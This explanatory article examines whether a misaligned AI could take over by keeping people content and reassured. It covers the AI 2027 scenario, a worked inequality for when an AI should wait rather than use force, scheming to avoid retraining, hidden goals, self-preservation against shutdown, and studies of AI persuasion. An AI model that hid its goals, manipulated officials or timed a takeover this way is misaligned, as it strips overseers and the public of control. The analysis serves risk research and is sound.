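# Whether a powerful AI could take over by making people believe that all is well

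## What the argument claims and where it comes from

An AI takeover is a change after which AI systems decide the course of events and humans can no longer reverse it. Most written accounts describe a sudden takeover, in which an AI outwits its makers, seizes weapons or releases a pathogen. Fewer accounts describe a quieter route that requires no war or coup. In these accounts, a powerful AI with goals its developers did not intend keeps people comfortable, entertained and reassured while the economy grows. By the time anyone has a strong reason to object, the AI controls too much for objecting to make a difference.

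Pacification here means the middle step of the argument, in which the AI keeps people content, distracted or reassured enough that they do not resist a loss of control. The idea comes from forum posts, research papers and scenarios written since about 2019, and most of it is inference. Researchers can measure parts of it in current systems, such as how far a conversation with a chatbot shifts a person's opinion. Nobody has observed the whole sequence, which would require an AI far more capable than the ones in those experiments.

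### The premises

The argument needs five premises, and it fails in a different way depending on which of them is false.

1. A misaligned AI exists and plans ahead. It pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject, and it can do so over months or years, including by waiting. Without such a system nobody is doing the pacifying. People might still lose influence, but through drift or at the hands of other people.
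2. Open conflict is risky for this AI. Humans could still switch it off, or a fight could wreck the data centres and factories it depends on. An AI that was sure of winning would have no need to keep anybody happy, so if this premise is false a takeover may remain likely, but it would come by force.
3. The AI can shape what people enjoy, believe and vote for. Otherwise it may want a quiet public but has no means of producing one, and has to rely on secrecy or luck.
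4. Economic growth and good news keep resistance low. This is a separate matter from persuasion, since someone can change their mind about a tax after talking to a chatbot and still march in the street when their job disappears. If prosperity fails to arrive, or fails to buy quiet, then persuasion has to do all the work, and against people with real grievances.
5. Meanwhile the AI gains power that people cannot take back. Take this away and a society has spent some years distracted and badly informed, which is a serious harm, but it can still vote, regulate or unplug its way out.

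If all five hold, humans lose control while most of them believe that things are going well. A chain like this is weaker than its links. Someone who gives each premise 80%, on the supposition that the earlier ones are true, ends up at about 33% for the lot. (The supposition matters, because the premises lean on each other: an AI able to run much of an economy is probably also good at persuading people.)

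Some people add the stronger claim that pacification only requires present trends to continue, so anyone who expects an interruption must argue for it. This default reasoning does not follow from the five premises, because the outcome could still be unusual even if each premise is possible.

### Misalignment and manipulation

In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call an AI misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or, in some contexts, society as a whole. They describe two ways this can happen. Developers may give a system a goal that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.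 A system may also learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The agent that went to the wrong place had learned the wrong goal and pursued it openly, and neither system was plotting anything. These experiments support the first half of premise 1, that training can produce goals nobody intended, but they do not show whether a system would conceal such a goal and work towards it for years. The experiment on feedback also has some bearing on premise 3, because the unintended skill in that case was persuasion.

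Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for an AI to escape human control: it has the capabilities, it has a propensity to use them against its overseers, and people deploy it somewhere it can do damage. Pacification, which makes voters contented and officials trusting, mainly affects the third condition, because these people decide which systems get access to the power grid, the banks and the army, and how much an AI may do without asking.

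Experts often define manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice. One of their examples shows why this is difficult. Researchers instructed the language model GPT-4 to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and it did so with facts about burning jet fuel and the strength of steel. Most readers will approve of that conversation, but a model given a less benign instruction would use the same ability to change deeply held beliefs.

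One way around the problem is to use a broad definition of AI deception, described in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), that covers any case in which a system's outputs are false or lead people to false beliefs, regardless of intent. This avoids having to settle whether a language model has beliefs. But ignoring intent is a serious drawback for the argument about pacification, because intent separates an AI with a plan from a badly designed product.

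The argument also covers more than manipulation in the usual sense. Suppose an AI cures several diseases and truthfully says so, and a voter who used to worry about the AI stops worrying. The voter would stand by the new opinion about the cures. If the AI also left out what it meant to do with the trust it had earned, some researchers would call its conduct as a whole manipulative, while others would find that hard to justify from any single message. Either way, the voter is no longer inclined to resist the AI. Premise 3 therefore has to cover honest influence and even good deeds, and a rule or filter aimed at lies would catch only part of what the premise describes.

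### An AI with a plan, a drift without one, and people who use AI

Pacification is easy to confuse with two other ways of losing control. In gradual disempowerment, human influence shrinks because AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, without any AI plotting to take over. In a human seizure of power, a politician, general or company head takes over using an obedient AI, perhaps with the same soothing media and flattering chatbots. Bengio and colleagues draw part of this distinction by separating active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

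The remedies differ. Making every AI faithful to its developers' intentions would prevent an AI from pursuing a plan of its own, but it would do little about drift and might help a would-be autocrat.

It could be hard to tell from outside whose plan an AI was serving. Bengio and colleagues discuss tampering, in which someone interferes with a model's development so that it follows a hidden objective. Some researchers fear that a small group could gain influence over very capable systems this way. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but it is not known whether anyone could do this to a leading model in practice. Some experts think ordinary security measures will be enough to prevent it.

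The fullest account of the drift is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It first asks why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is deliberate action: people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The paper gives more weight to a less visible reason, which is that these institutions cannot run without people. A company needs workers, and it needs customers, who have money mainly because they work for someone else. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably satisfied.

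Suppose AI does most work better and more cheaply than people. Companies that insist on human decisions then lose ground to companies that don't. Money moves away from training people and towards systems that an owner can copy for the price of the computing power, so fewer people have the skills to compete and the next round of replacement is easier. Strikes lose their force when employers can replace the strikers with AI. A state that draws its revenue from AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens have a voice. Political intervention also becomes less likely, because the companies that gain from the change can spend their gains on influencing policy and public opinion, and the new policies make them richer still. According to the argument, people may be unable to stop this even if they notice it, because every institution they might use to resist is under the same pressure.

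Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild form of economic disempowerment from a severe one. In the mild form, relative disempowerment, people live well on capital income, redistribution or a basic income, but their share of economic decisions keeps shrinking. Growth is high and other economic statistics look excellent, so the prosperity may mask the shift in power. In the severe form, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to get necessities even though the economy is rich by the usual measures.

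This argument is based on incentives, and there is a gap in the historical evidence for it. The authors hold that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests *only* because they needed human participation, but they admit that nobody has ever seen that need disappear. The steady labour share was measured while institutions still needed people, so we can't use it to predict how a society would behave once they don't. States pay pensions to people whose work they no longer need, which suggests that law and habit can protect people for some time after their labour has stopped mattering. This doesn't refute the claim, because pensioners also vote and have working children.

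The paper makes premise 5 easier to believe. Power would pass to AI systems for ordinary commercial reasons, so an AI with designs of its own would not have to start the process, only avoid disturbing it. But if drift alone can lead to the same outcome, then signs of drift (companies delegating decisions, officials asking a chatbot for advice) are not evidence that any AI is pursuing a plan.

### How the idea developed

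In *What failure looks like*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 March 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued against the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. He described two slower problems. One is that institutions come to optimise what they can measure until the measures mislead them. The other, which rests on an argument about selection, matters more for the origin of pacification.

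Training searches through an enormous number of possible behaviours and keeps the ones that score well. A system that wants influence will also score well, because scoring well gets it influence. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that wants responsibility. *What failure looks like* describes such systems starting by providing useful services, making reasonable-looking policy recommendations and trying to help people feel happy. Christiano did not know how often training would produce them. He was somewhat reassured that training changes systems gradually, so a system may learn roughly the right goal before it can fake one, but he still found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

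In his main ending, the influence-seekers openly stop cooperating, probably during a war or a disaster, once society could no longer recover from a simultaneous failure of its automated systems. He also allowed for a quieter ending, in which leaders discover that the automated institutions under them no longer follow orders, or the systems gain control legally or by manipulation. The post added a reason why pleasing people might prevail even if no human or machine initially thought of it as a strategy.

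Christiano discussed reversal again with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other options left, and the collective they have created could clearly stop them from undoing the delegation. This is the simplest form of premise 5, and it doesn't require deception.

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), dated 20 November 2020, came between the post and the podcast. Its subtitle is a question about "AI takeover without AGI or agency", where AGI means an AI with general abilities at the human level. It describes governments, advertisers and ideological movements using tools such as news feeds, chatbots retrained to persuade, and software that coaches human persuaders. None of the AI in it is scheming. Daniel Kokotajlo expected these tools to improve slowly and defences to improve as well,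 leaving society somewhat worse at reasoning together, though not massively so. He thought even a small decline was important, because a society that is worse at noticing and solving problems in general will be worse at noticing and solving this one. He also held that the date to watch is when it becomes too late for anyone to reduce the risk, which may be long before a visible takeover. He gave a 5% probability that the whole problem is more important than AI alignment in the traditional sense.

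Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, addressed a difficulty that Kokotajlo had mostly passed over. Political canvassing and propaganda seem to have small effects, and there is an evolutionary argument that people should be hard for strangers to sway. Barnes thought that persuasion could have larger effects with more time spent on each person. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than advertisements do, but human attention is scarce. An AI companion (a chatbot for friendship, romance or emotional support) or an AI assistant can give users as much attention as they want.

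She tried to define precisely what would count as a persuasive AI. A moderately persuasive companion would have a 50% chance of forming an emotional bond with a given person after some months, and would then affect that person's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. A moderately persuasive assistant would earn trust by being right about things the user can check, and the user would then rely on it for things they can't check, even to summarise the news. Her hardest test was whether an AI could talk to a person who knew it might be lying and, half the time, leave that person trusting it above other sources.

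Barnes gave the companion and the assistant each a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and gave the hardest test a 15% chance. She called these figures "very made-up". Bengio and colleagues note that companion apps had attracted tens of millions of users by early 2026, which shows that people will use such products but not that the products influence them as much as a spouse would.

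In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes also judged persuasion, as a problem distinct from misalignment, to be perhaps a tenth as large as the standard scenarios of alignment failure. That estimate covers only people and ideologies using persuasive AI. She suggested separately that about a quarter of the alignment scenarios would involve persuasion on the scale of a whole society, and this quarter includes the case of a misaligned AI that pacifies the public. Barnes expected that once an AI could plan at a superhuman level, manipulation would be one of several tools it might use to gain power.

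### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo later wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known story that combines these elements, with Alexander and several other co-authors. It follows an invented American company called OpenBrain through a race with a Chinese rival. The story has two endings, and the authors wrote the one called "race" according to what seemed most plausible to them. They say they are not particularly attached to it, and they compare guessing the strategy of such an AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

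In AI 2027, a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that the company's newest system, Agent-4, may be misaligned. The public backlash is massive, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. A committee of company and government representatives still votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests.

Agent-5 concentrates on the people who make decisions. It makes sure the committee sees plenty of evidence for trusting it and none that would make the members want to slow down. By December, powerful members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders can talk to it directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day. It could perhaps launch a coup, but humans could probably still shut it down, so it works through the existing political system and mostly follows the rules. GDP is growing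 rapidly, politics has become friendlier and less partisan, and every phone has wonderful new apps. AI 2027 says this was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

The public gets Agent-5 in 2028. People lose their jobs, but governments advised by AI handle the transition so skilfully and generously that people are happy to be replaced, and the researchers who predicted disaster are mocked. Agent-5 gains military power by persuading the American armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same case in Beijing. By the end of the year, special economic zones in the two countries are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the AIs broker a peace built around a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly inherits the goals of both. Most people now collect a luxurious basic income or work in jobs that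 are only for show. Most of those who are still frightened choose "hyper-entertainment" over complaining online to no effect. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that humans are in the way of its expansion and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

Mass entertainment plays almost no part in how humans lose control in AI 2027. The hyper-entertainment appears in 2029, more than a year after what its authors consider the last chance to keep control. Public opinion doesn't decide the outcome either. In November 2027 most Americans favour negotiating with China, but the President continues the race. The persuasion that matters takes place among a few officials and executives who were already inclined to proceed, and it doesn't have to be extraordinary. The authors decline to claim that a superintelligence could convince any human of anything, and they think the plot would still make sense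 if Agent-5 were only as politically skilled as a typical corporate lobbyist.

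## Why a misaligned AI might choose contentment over force

Agent-5 in AI 2027 avoids a coup because it might lose, but even an AI that expected to win would have a reason to hold back. It runs on chips in data centres, and it needs people to operate the power stations, replace broken servers and make new chips. If a war killed those people or wrecked their workplaces, the AI's hardware would start to fail and nobody would be able to repair it.

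*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that it may be rational for an AI with a strong drive to preserve itself to end its dependence on people first, and then to make sure that they can't disable it. Until robots can do the physical work, it could still gain power by covertly influencing leaders and public opinion, paying people and companies to carry out tasks, or hacking critical infrastructure. It would also have reason to hide its goals while people were stronger.

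Economic growth helps a misaligned AI because the boom that keeps people satisfied also pays for the robots, power plants and chip factories that will make human labour unnecessary. An early attack would interrupt that investment. The AI may still use force eventually, but it expects that waiting will put it in a better position or make fighting unnecessary.

### When waiting beats acting now

The choice comes down to a comparison of two gambles. Let f be the probability that force succeeds if the AI uses it today. Let w be the probability that a takeover succeeds after T years of waiting, and let q be the probability, in each of those years, that the AI stays undetected and in place. Waiting is the better gamble if

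q^T × w > f

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose force has a 30% chance of success today, and a takeover in five years would have a 95% chance. If q, the AI's chance of lasting each year, is 0.9, it has a 59% chance of lasting all five. Waiting then gives it a 56% chance of success (0.59 × 0.95), nearly twice its chance if it attacks now. If q is 0.75, it has only a 24% chance of lasting five years, so waiting gives it a 23% chance of success and attacking now is better. The two options are equally good when q is about 0.79.

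Going from 30% to 95% in five years means that the AI's chance of success grows by about 26% a year. That is enough to make up for the risk of waiting if q is 0.9, which requires growth of 11% a year, but not if q is 0.75, which requires 33%. The AI can also reconsider every month instead of committing to five years, and stop waiting when its prospects stop improving or people become suspicious.

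So far the inequality treats a takeover by force as worth as much as a peaceful one. If war would destroy half of what the AI wants, a 30% chance of winning by force is worth only as much as a 15% chance of winning peacefully, and the break-even q falls to 0.69. The table shows how much the answer depends on the starting position.

| Invented case, with w = 0.95 and T = 5 | Waiting wins if q is above |
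|---|---|
| Force has a 5% chance now | 0.55 |
| Force has a 30% chance now, and war destroys half the prize | 0.69 |
| Force has a 30% chance now | 0.79 |
| Force has a 60% chance now | 0.91 |

An AI that would almost certainly lose a fight gives up little by waiting, even if its position is shaky. One that would probably win has reason to wait only if it believes its position is very secure. So the incentive to keep people content is greatest while the AI is weak but improving quickly, and it weakens as the AI becomes able to win.

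A model in which the AI never gains by waiting helps to show what the argument depends on. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) describes an AI that receives a steady reward for as long as it runs, but faces a fixed probability at every step that people will shut it down. The AI can instead give up some reward once to "confront" them, after which it is permanently safe from shutdown. If the risk of shutdown is 1% per step and each future step counts 1% less than the one before, obedience is worth about 50 steps of reward, and confrontation is worth 99 steps minus the reward given up. The AI should therefore confront people unless it would have to give up more than about 49 steps of reward to do so. If confrontation is worthwhile at all, it is worthwhile immediately, because delay only adds risk.

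Saklakov gets this result by assuming that confrontation always succeeds. This assumption sets both f and w to 1 in the waiting inequality, so waiting is a mistake whenever q is below 1. Waiting only makes sense for an AI that might lose today and expects better odds later, which is what premise 2 requires.

According to a theorem in the same paper, no peaceful arrangement is stable if the AI would lose nothing by confronting people, because either the AI attacks or people see the danger and shut it down first. The proof assumes that both sides are rational and know each other's incentives. Pacification would break the second assumption by misleading people about the AI's incentives. People who believe that an AI is on their side have no reason to strike first, so the peace can last as long as they believe it.

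### Whether a model lasts long enough to wait

The weakest number in the example is q. An AI can lose its place because somebody discovers what it is doing, or simply because a better model comes out. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, the leader changed 17 times. The median leader lasted about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

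These figures somewhat exaggerate the turnover, since Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. They also measure only which model is ahead, and a bank may keep using an overtaken model for years. But the plan needs an AI that people trust with more and more, and they will probably give the most important work to the newest system. If a model had an even chance each year of keeping an influential position, waiting five years in the example above would be worth 0.03, a tenth of the value of attacking now.

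Further training is a danger too, because it could change what the AI wants. For an AI with some peculiar goal, ending up with a different one would be about as bad as deletion. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, says that to try to avoid this, a model only has to notice that it can better achieve its goals by performing well in training, so that it escapes modification and gets power later. The report finds it less plausible that models only somewhat better than humans would easily go on to look for chances to escape. If people monitor a model heavily and set traps for it, it has very little room to explore without getting caught. So q depends partly on how hard people look. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments, companies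 and society complacent. In that case q would rise without the AI doing anything.

Several writers think the first takeover attempts might come early and fail, because models are soon discarded or replaced. According to the forum post *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning*, a model in testing has limited time to act, since developers may discard it afterwards, and it would know that more capable AIs with other goals are coming. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows that an AI with a 10% chance of success might try anyway for this reason, but maintains that an AI with a 95% chance would still be a significantly new situation. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also think that an AI that knew it would be replaced could be under pressure to act without being certain that its plan would work. Failed attempts would make a takeover through pacification less plausible, because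 it is hard to keep people reassured about AI after one has tried to take over.

The usual reply is that successive models might share the same goals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and versions 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 had followed by the end of May 2026. If four models in such a series all had the same hidden goal, replacing one with the next would make little difference to that goal's prospects. The relevant q would then be the chance that the goal survives the year, which could be much higher than the chance that any one model does.

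This reply assumes that training produces the same hidden goal every time. If the goal comes from something developers do in every training run, such as rewarding answers that please the evaluators, it may well recur. If it comes from chance, there is no particular reason to expect it again. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning* argues that developers could make such an overlap very unlikely through modest changes to a model's structure and to its seed, the random starting point of training. The model would also need reason to believe that its successors will share its goals. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, another forum post, considers AIs that help to build their successors because they see them as a good stand-in for their own goals. It warns that the successors may turn out to be misaligned with those AIs too. An AI that waits for its successors faces the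 same risk.

Even if one company's successive models all had the goal, that might not be enough either, because the lead on the Epoch AI index has passed between companies. The goal would have to appear in whichever company's model was ahead, or models from different developers would have to cooperate.

The reply is much stronger if the AI designs its successor, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027, because it can then try to give the next system its own goals instead of relying on luck. The waiting argument therefore applies poorly to models that people train and replace every few months. It applies better to a later period when AIs do most of the research and people no longer follow it closely, but an AI would have to survive until then.

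### Why not make a deal instead

Besides attacking or waiting, an AI with limited power could offer its work in return for something it wants, ask for legal rights, or openly argue for its goals. A reliable deal would also remove the gamble. Suppose the AI considered a secure share of the world's resources to be 70% as good as having all of them. In the running example, the deal would be worth 0.7, against 0.56 for waiting and 0.3 for force. The 70% is also invented, and the real figure would depend on what the AI wants. An AI that wanted to solve a few mathematical problems might be satisfied with one data centre, whereas one that wanted as many copies of something as possible would always be better off with more resources.

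The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein take the deal seriously. They argue that AIs with the right to make contracts and hold property could trade with people repeatedly, to the benefit of both sides. The economist Robin Hanson trusts a body of law that all parties accept, under which people could live on income from what they own. These arguments have some merit. Rich people rarely find it worthwhile to rob poor ones, and an AI that owned property would want courts to protect it from other AIs. If those courts let AIs take everything from people who no longer work, an AI that expected to become obsolete might worry that the same would happen to it.

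*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) summarises these positions and then tests the general hope behind them with a game theory model. In bargaining, each side can only count on what it would get if the talks failed. For people, that could be less than they had before AI existed, because the AI might fight them or outcompete them for land and energy. If the AI doesn't care about people, they stay as well off as before only while it needs something they supply or they can do it serious damage.

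To illustrate the condition with more invented numbers, suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. People then need a quarter of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. In Mohseni's model, a division that benefits both sides exists as long as the AI would lose more than a quarter of its output without people, provided that a quarter is also enough to sustain human workers and institutions. Once the AI can produce more than three quarters of its output alone, trade by itself no longer secures the old standard of living. If the AI needs no human help, people would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce for such a division to exist.

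The condition for trade doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. A brilliant AI that still needs electricians has a reason to pay them. Capability does weaken the threat of damage, because the same amount of destruction is a smaller loss to an AI that produces more. Bargaining is therefore a strong alternative in the early years but becomes a weak one if the AI stops depending on people. Mohseni assumes that this dependence will end and doesn't derive it from the model. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from their proposal, since these might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them.

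A deal made in the early years may not last. Mohseni borrows a point from the theory of war, that a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the weakening party may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect a deal with a self-preserving AI to hold only until the AI acquires the capabilities it needs for a takeover. They contrast this with peace between two nuclear powers, which is stable because neither can be sure of surviving an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the possible result as a security dilemma, in which people fear that AI is becoming more powerful than they are and the AI anticipates that they may try to shut it down.

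These problems give the AI a motive to pacify people even if it would have preferred a deal. People are losing power relative to the AI, so their best chance to act is early, and the AI benefits if they don't notice. Honest negotiation would alert them, because the AI would have to begin by admitting that its goals differ from theirs. Developers who learned this would have good reason to retrain it or switch it off, and it isn't obvious how they could commit themselves not to.

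The objection still partly holds, because people could change the facts on which the AI bases its decision. If they found a way to make credible promises to AIs, a deal would be worth more, and some AIs that would otherwise have waited might come forward. But people would find it hard to tell how well this was working, because for years an AI that trades honestly and an AI that is waiting would both do good work, earn trust and accumulate resources lawfully.

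### What the AI would do with the time

The AI would use the time to automate physical work. Mohseni names two developments that would end its dependence on people: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that close the supply chain for computing. In a closed supply chain, machines mine the materials, generate the power, make the chips, and build and repair the other machines without human help. Mohseni also notes that this dependence might never end, because new tasks for people may keep appearing, as they have after earlier waves of automation. The AI would then still need people.

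The AI would need to automate only mines, power stations, transport, chip factories and robot factories. It would have no use for restaurants, football clubs or most of medicine, so people could keep working there after it stopped needing human labour. It would also have little need to speed up automation itself, given the commercial pressure to automate that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

An AI could persuade people through a screen, but it would need millions of robots to run an economy without them. It could therefore be extremely persuasive years before it could do without human workers. It is not obvious what such an AI would gain from its persuasiveness, since if it seized power and people stopped working, its own data centres would shut down.

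Persuasion could at least gain the AI time. In the inequality, it raises q, because people who trust an AI are less likely to investigate it, and officials who rely on it will resist replacing it. It could also raise w if the AI talked governments and investors into building robots and power plants sooner. An AI that influenced how its developers trained the next model could also protect its goals, which would address the worst weakness of waiting.

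An AI might even be able to govern without robots. Dictators depend on the labour of millions of people and stay in power partly because it is hard for everyone to stop working at once. A persuasive AI could in principle direct an economy staffed by humans in a similar way, probably with less resentment. In Mohseni's model, the need for human labour gives people leverage, but contented people see no reason to withhold their labour.

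Control of this kind would remain fragile. Dictators fall, sometimes within days, when enough soldiers and workers stop obeying. An AI that governed by persuasion would have to keep persuading every newly promoted engineer and every newly elected minister, and a single well-documented leak might be enough to turn them against it. Until the robots are ready, persuasion can protect the AI, but people could still take back control, so this would not yet be a takeover in the sense of premise 5.

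### What could happen to people afterwards

Once an AI no longer needs human labour, it has no more reason to be patient. It has little to fear from a conflict, and the people it kept content have nothing left to bargain with. What it does next depends on its goals, and the literature describes three broad outcomes.

The AI might kill people, as Consensus-1 does in AI 2027. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe this as the extreme case of self-preservation, since dead people can pose no further threat. Competition for resources could lead to the same result. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites as an optimist about human jobs, makes an exception for a world in which energy can be turned into more computing. Starving people to make more AI could then be profitable. Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. This is a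 fair answer to the argument about threats, since powerless people are not dangerous, but it doesn't address Smith's point about resources, because they still need farmland, water and electricity.

The AI might also neglect people until they die out. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point to the mass extinction of species that humans are unintentionally causing. The forum post *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* applies a related idea to a fairly hopeful future, in which AIs are somewhat nice, defences work, and the Earth begins as a protected zone. Even then, the post's guess is that most biological humans would die, or die out, some 10 to 80 years later, though it describes 80 years as very unrealistic. It argues that because digital minds are easy to copy, if even one lineage tries to take as many resources as it can, it will leave more copies than the others, and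 eventually no unclaimed resources will remain in the solar system. The post acknowledges a great deal of uncertainty, and its guess assumes that no authority is strong enough to stop such a lineage.

Finally, the AI might keep people comfortable, which could take only a small share of its resources. If AI made resources a thousand times as productive, a thousandth of them would give people their old standard of living. An AI that cared about people a little might spare that much. In Mohseni's model, however, a little care is not enough if the AI's goals are insatiable. As such an AI becomes more capable, it can do more with every unit of resources, so it gives up more by leaving people even a thousandth. The degree of care that people need from it then approaches perfect alignment. This result would not hold for an AI whose wants level off at some point, and a little care from it might be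 enough.

If the comfort lasts, it is unclear whether contented people who no longer control anything have lost something. The philosopher Robert Nozick offered a way to think about this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You would choose the experiences beforehand, but once inside you would not know you were in the tank. Everyone else could plug in too, so you wouldn't be abandoning anybody. Nozick thought most people would refuse, and he took this to show that things other than experiences matter to them. People want to do certain things, not merely feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person and to have contact with a reality that nobody has constructed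 for them.

Most pacified people would be much better off than the person in the tank. Their friends, meals and children would be real. But they would be wrong about one important thing, who decides what happens to their society, and would falsely believe they were governing it when they voted or debated. Nozick also imagined a case closer to theirs, a "result machine" that produces in the world any result you would have produced yourself. The results are real and the experiences needn't be false, yet he found something disturbing in a machine that lives people's lives for them. On his view, people whom an AI has made healthy, rich and safe have still lost something if they no longer have a part in producing those results.

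Someone who thinks that only experiences matter will answer that these people have lost nothing, since their lives feel as good as before, or better. They may also never have had much control, since a single vote almost never decides an election and most people in history have lived under rulers they didn't choose. The intuition against the machine may come partly from attachment to the life one already has. If you learned today that you had been in the machine all along, and that your family and your work were part of the programme, you might well ask to stay.

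This second answer is hard to refute, but it applies only to people whose comfort continues. Even someone who cares only about experiences has a reason to want control, because people would need it if their experiences got worse. A badly governed public can sometimes remove its government, but people whom an AI keeps comfortable cannot remove the AI. If its goals change or it finds another use for their land, their contentment gives it no reason to spare them.

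## How strongly AI can change what people believe

Premise 3 requires an AI that can shape what people believe, and researchers can test part of this on existing systems. They ask people for an opinion, have them talk to a chatbot instructed to change it, and then ask again. People usually answer on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The result is the average shift compared with a control group that had no such conversation. An average shift of 10 percentage points (pp) could mean that everybody moved by 10, or that a fifth of the participants moved by 50 and the rest didn't move, so it isn't the percentage of people who changed sides.

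### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI was one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

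The researchers tried to give the humans a fair chance. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth back. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

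| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Best workers from the tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

AI's own effect was about 13 pp. For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1.0 pp, which could be chance. (The lead in the last row comes from a comparison within one experiment. On the same basis, the debaters had been 6.0 pp behind before the coaching.)

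The AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to come from the volume of its writing. A debater took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in an average conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of checkable claims predicted the size of the effect very well.

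Superhuman persuasion means changing minds more effectively than the most persuasive humans, and current models meet that standard in text conversations with strangers about policy. This isn't evidence that they know techniques humans don't, since a debater who could write 300 words in a second might do just as well. The experiment also slowed the humans down a little by not letting them paste in prepared answers, which a real campaign would use.

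In the fourth experiment, participants received a bonus of £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 percentage points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants got a new £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

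### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A much larger study a year earlier, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), looked for what makes AI persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Some of the study's often-quoted numbers are easy to misread.

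Persuasion rises by 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training. If that trend held, adding another 10 percentage points through initial training alone would take about two million times as much computing power. The researchers found no reliable relationship between this computing power and persuasion among models that AI companies had trained further by their own methods.

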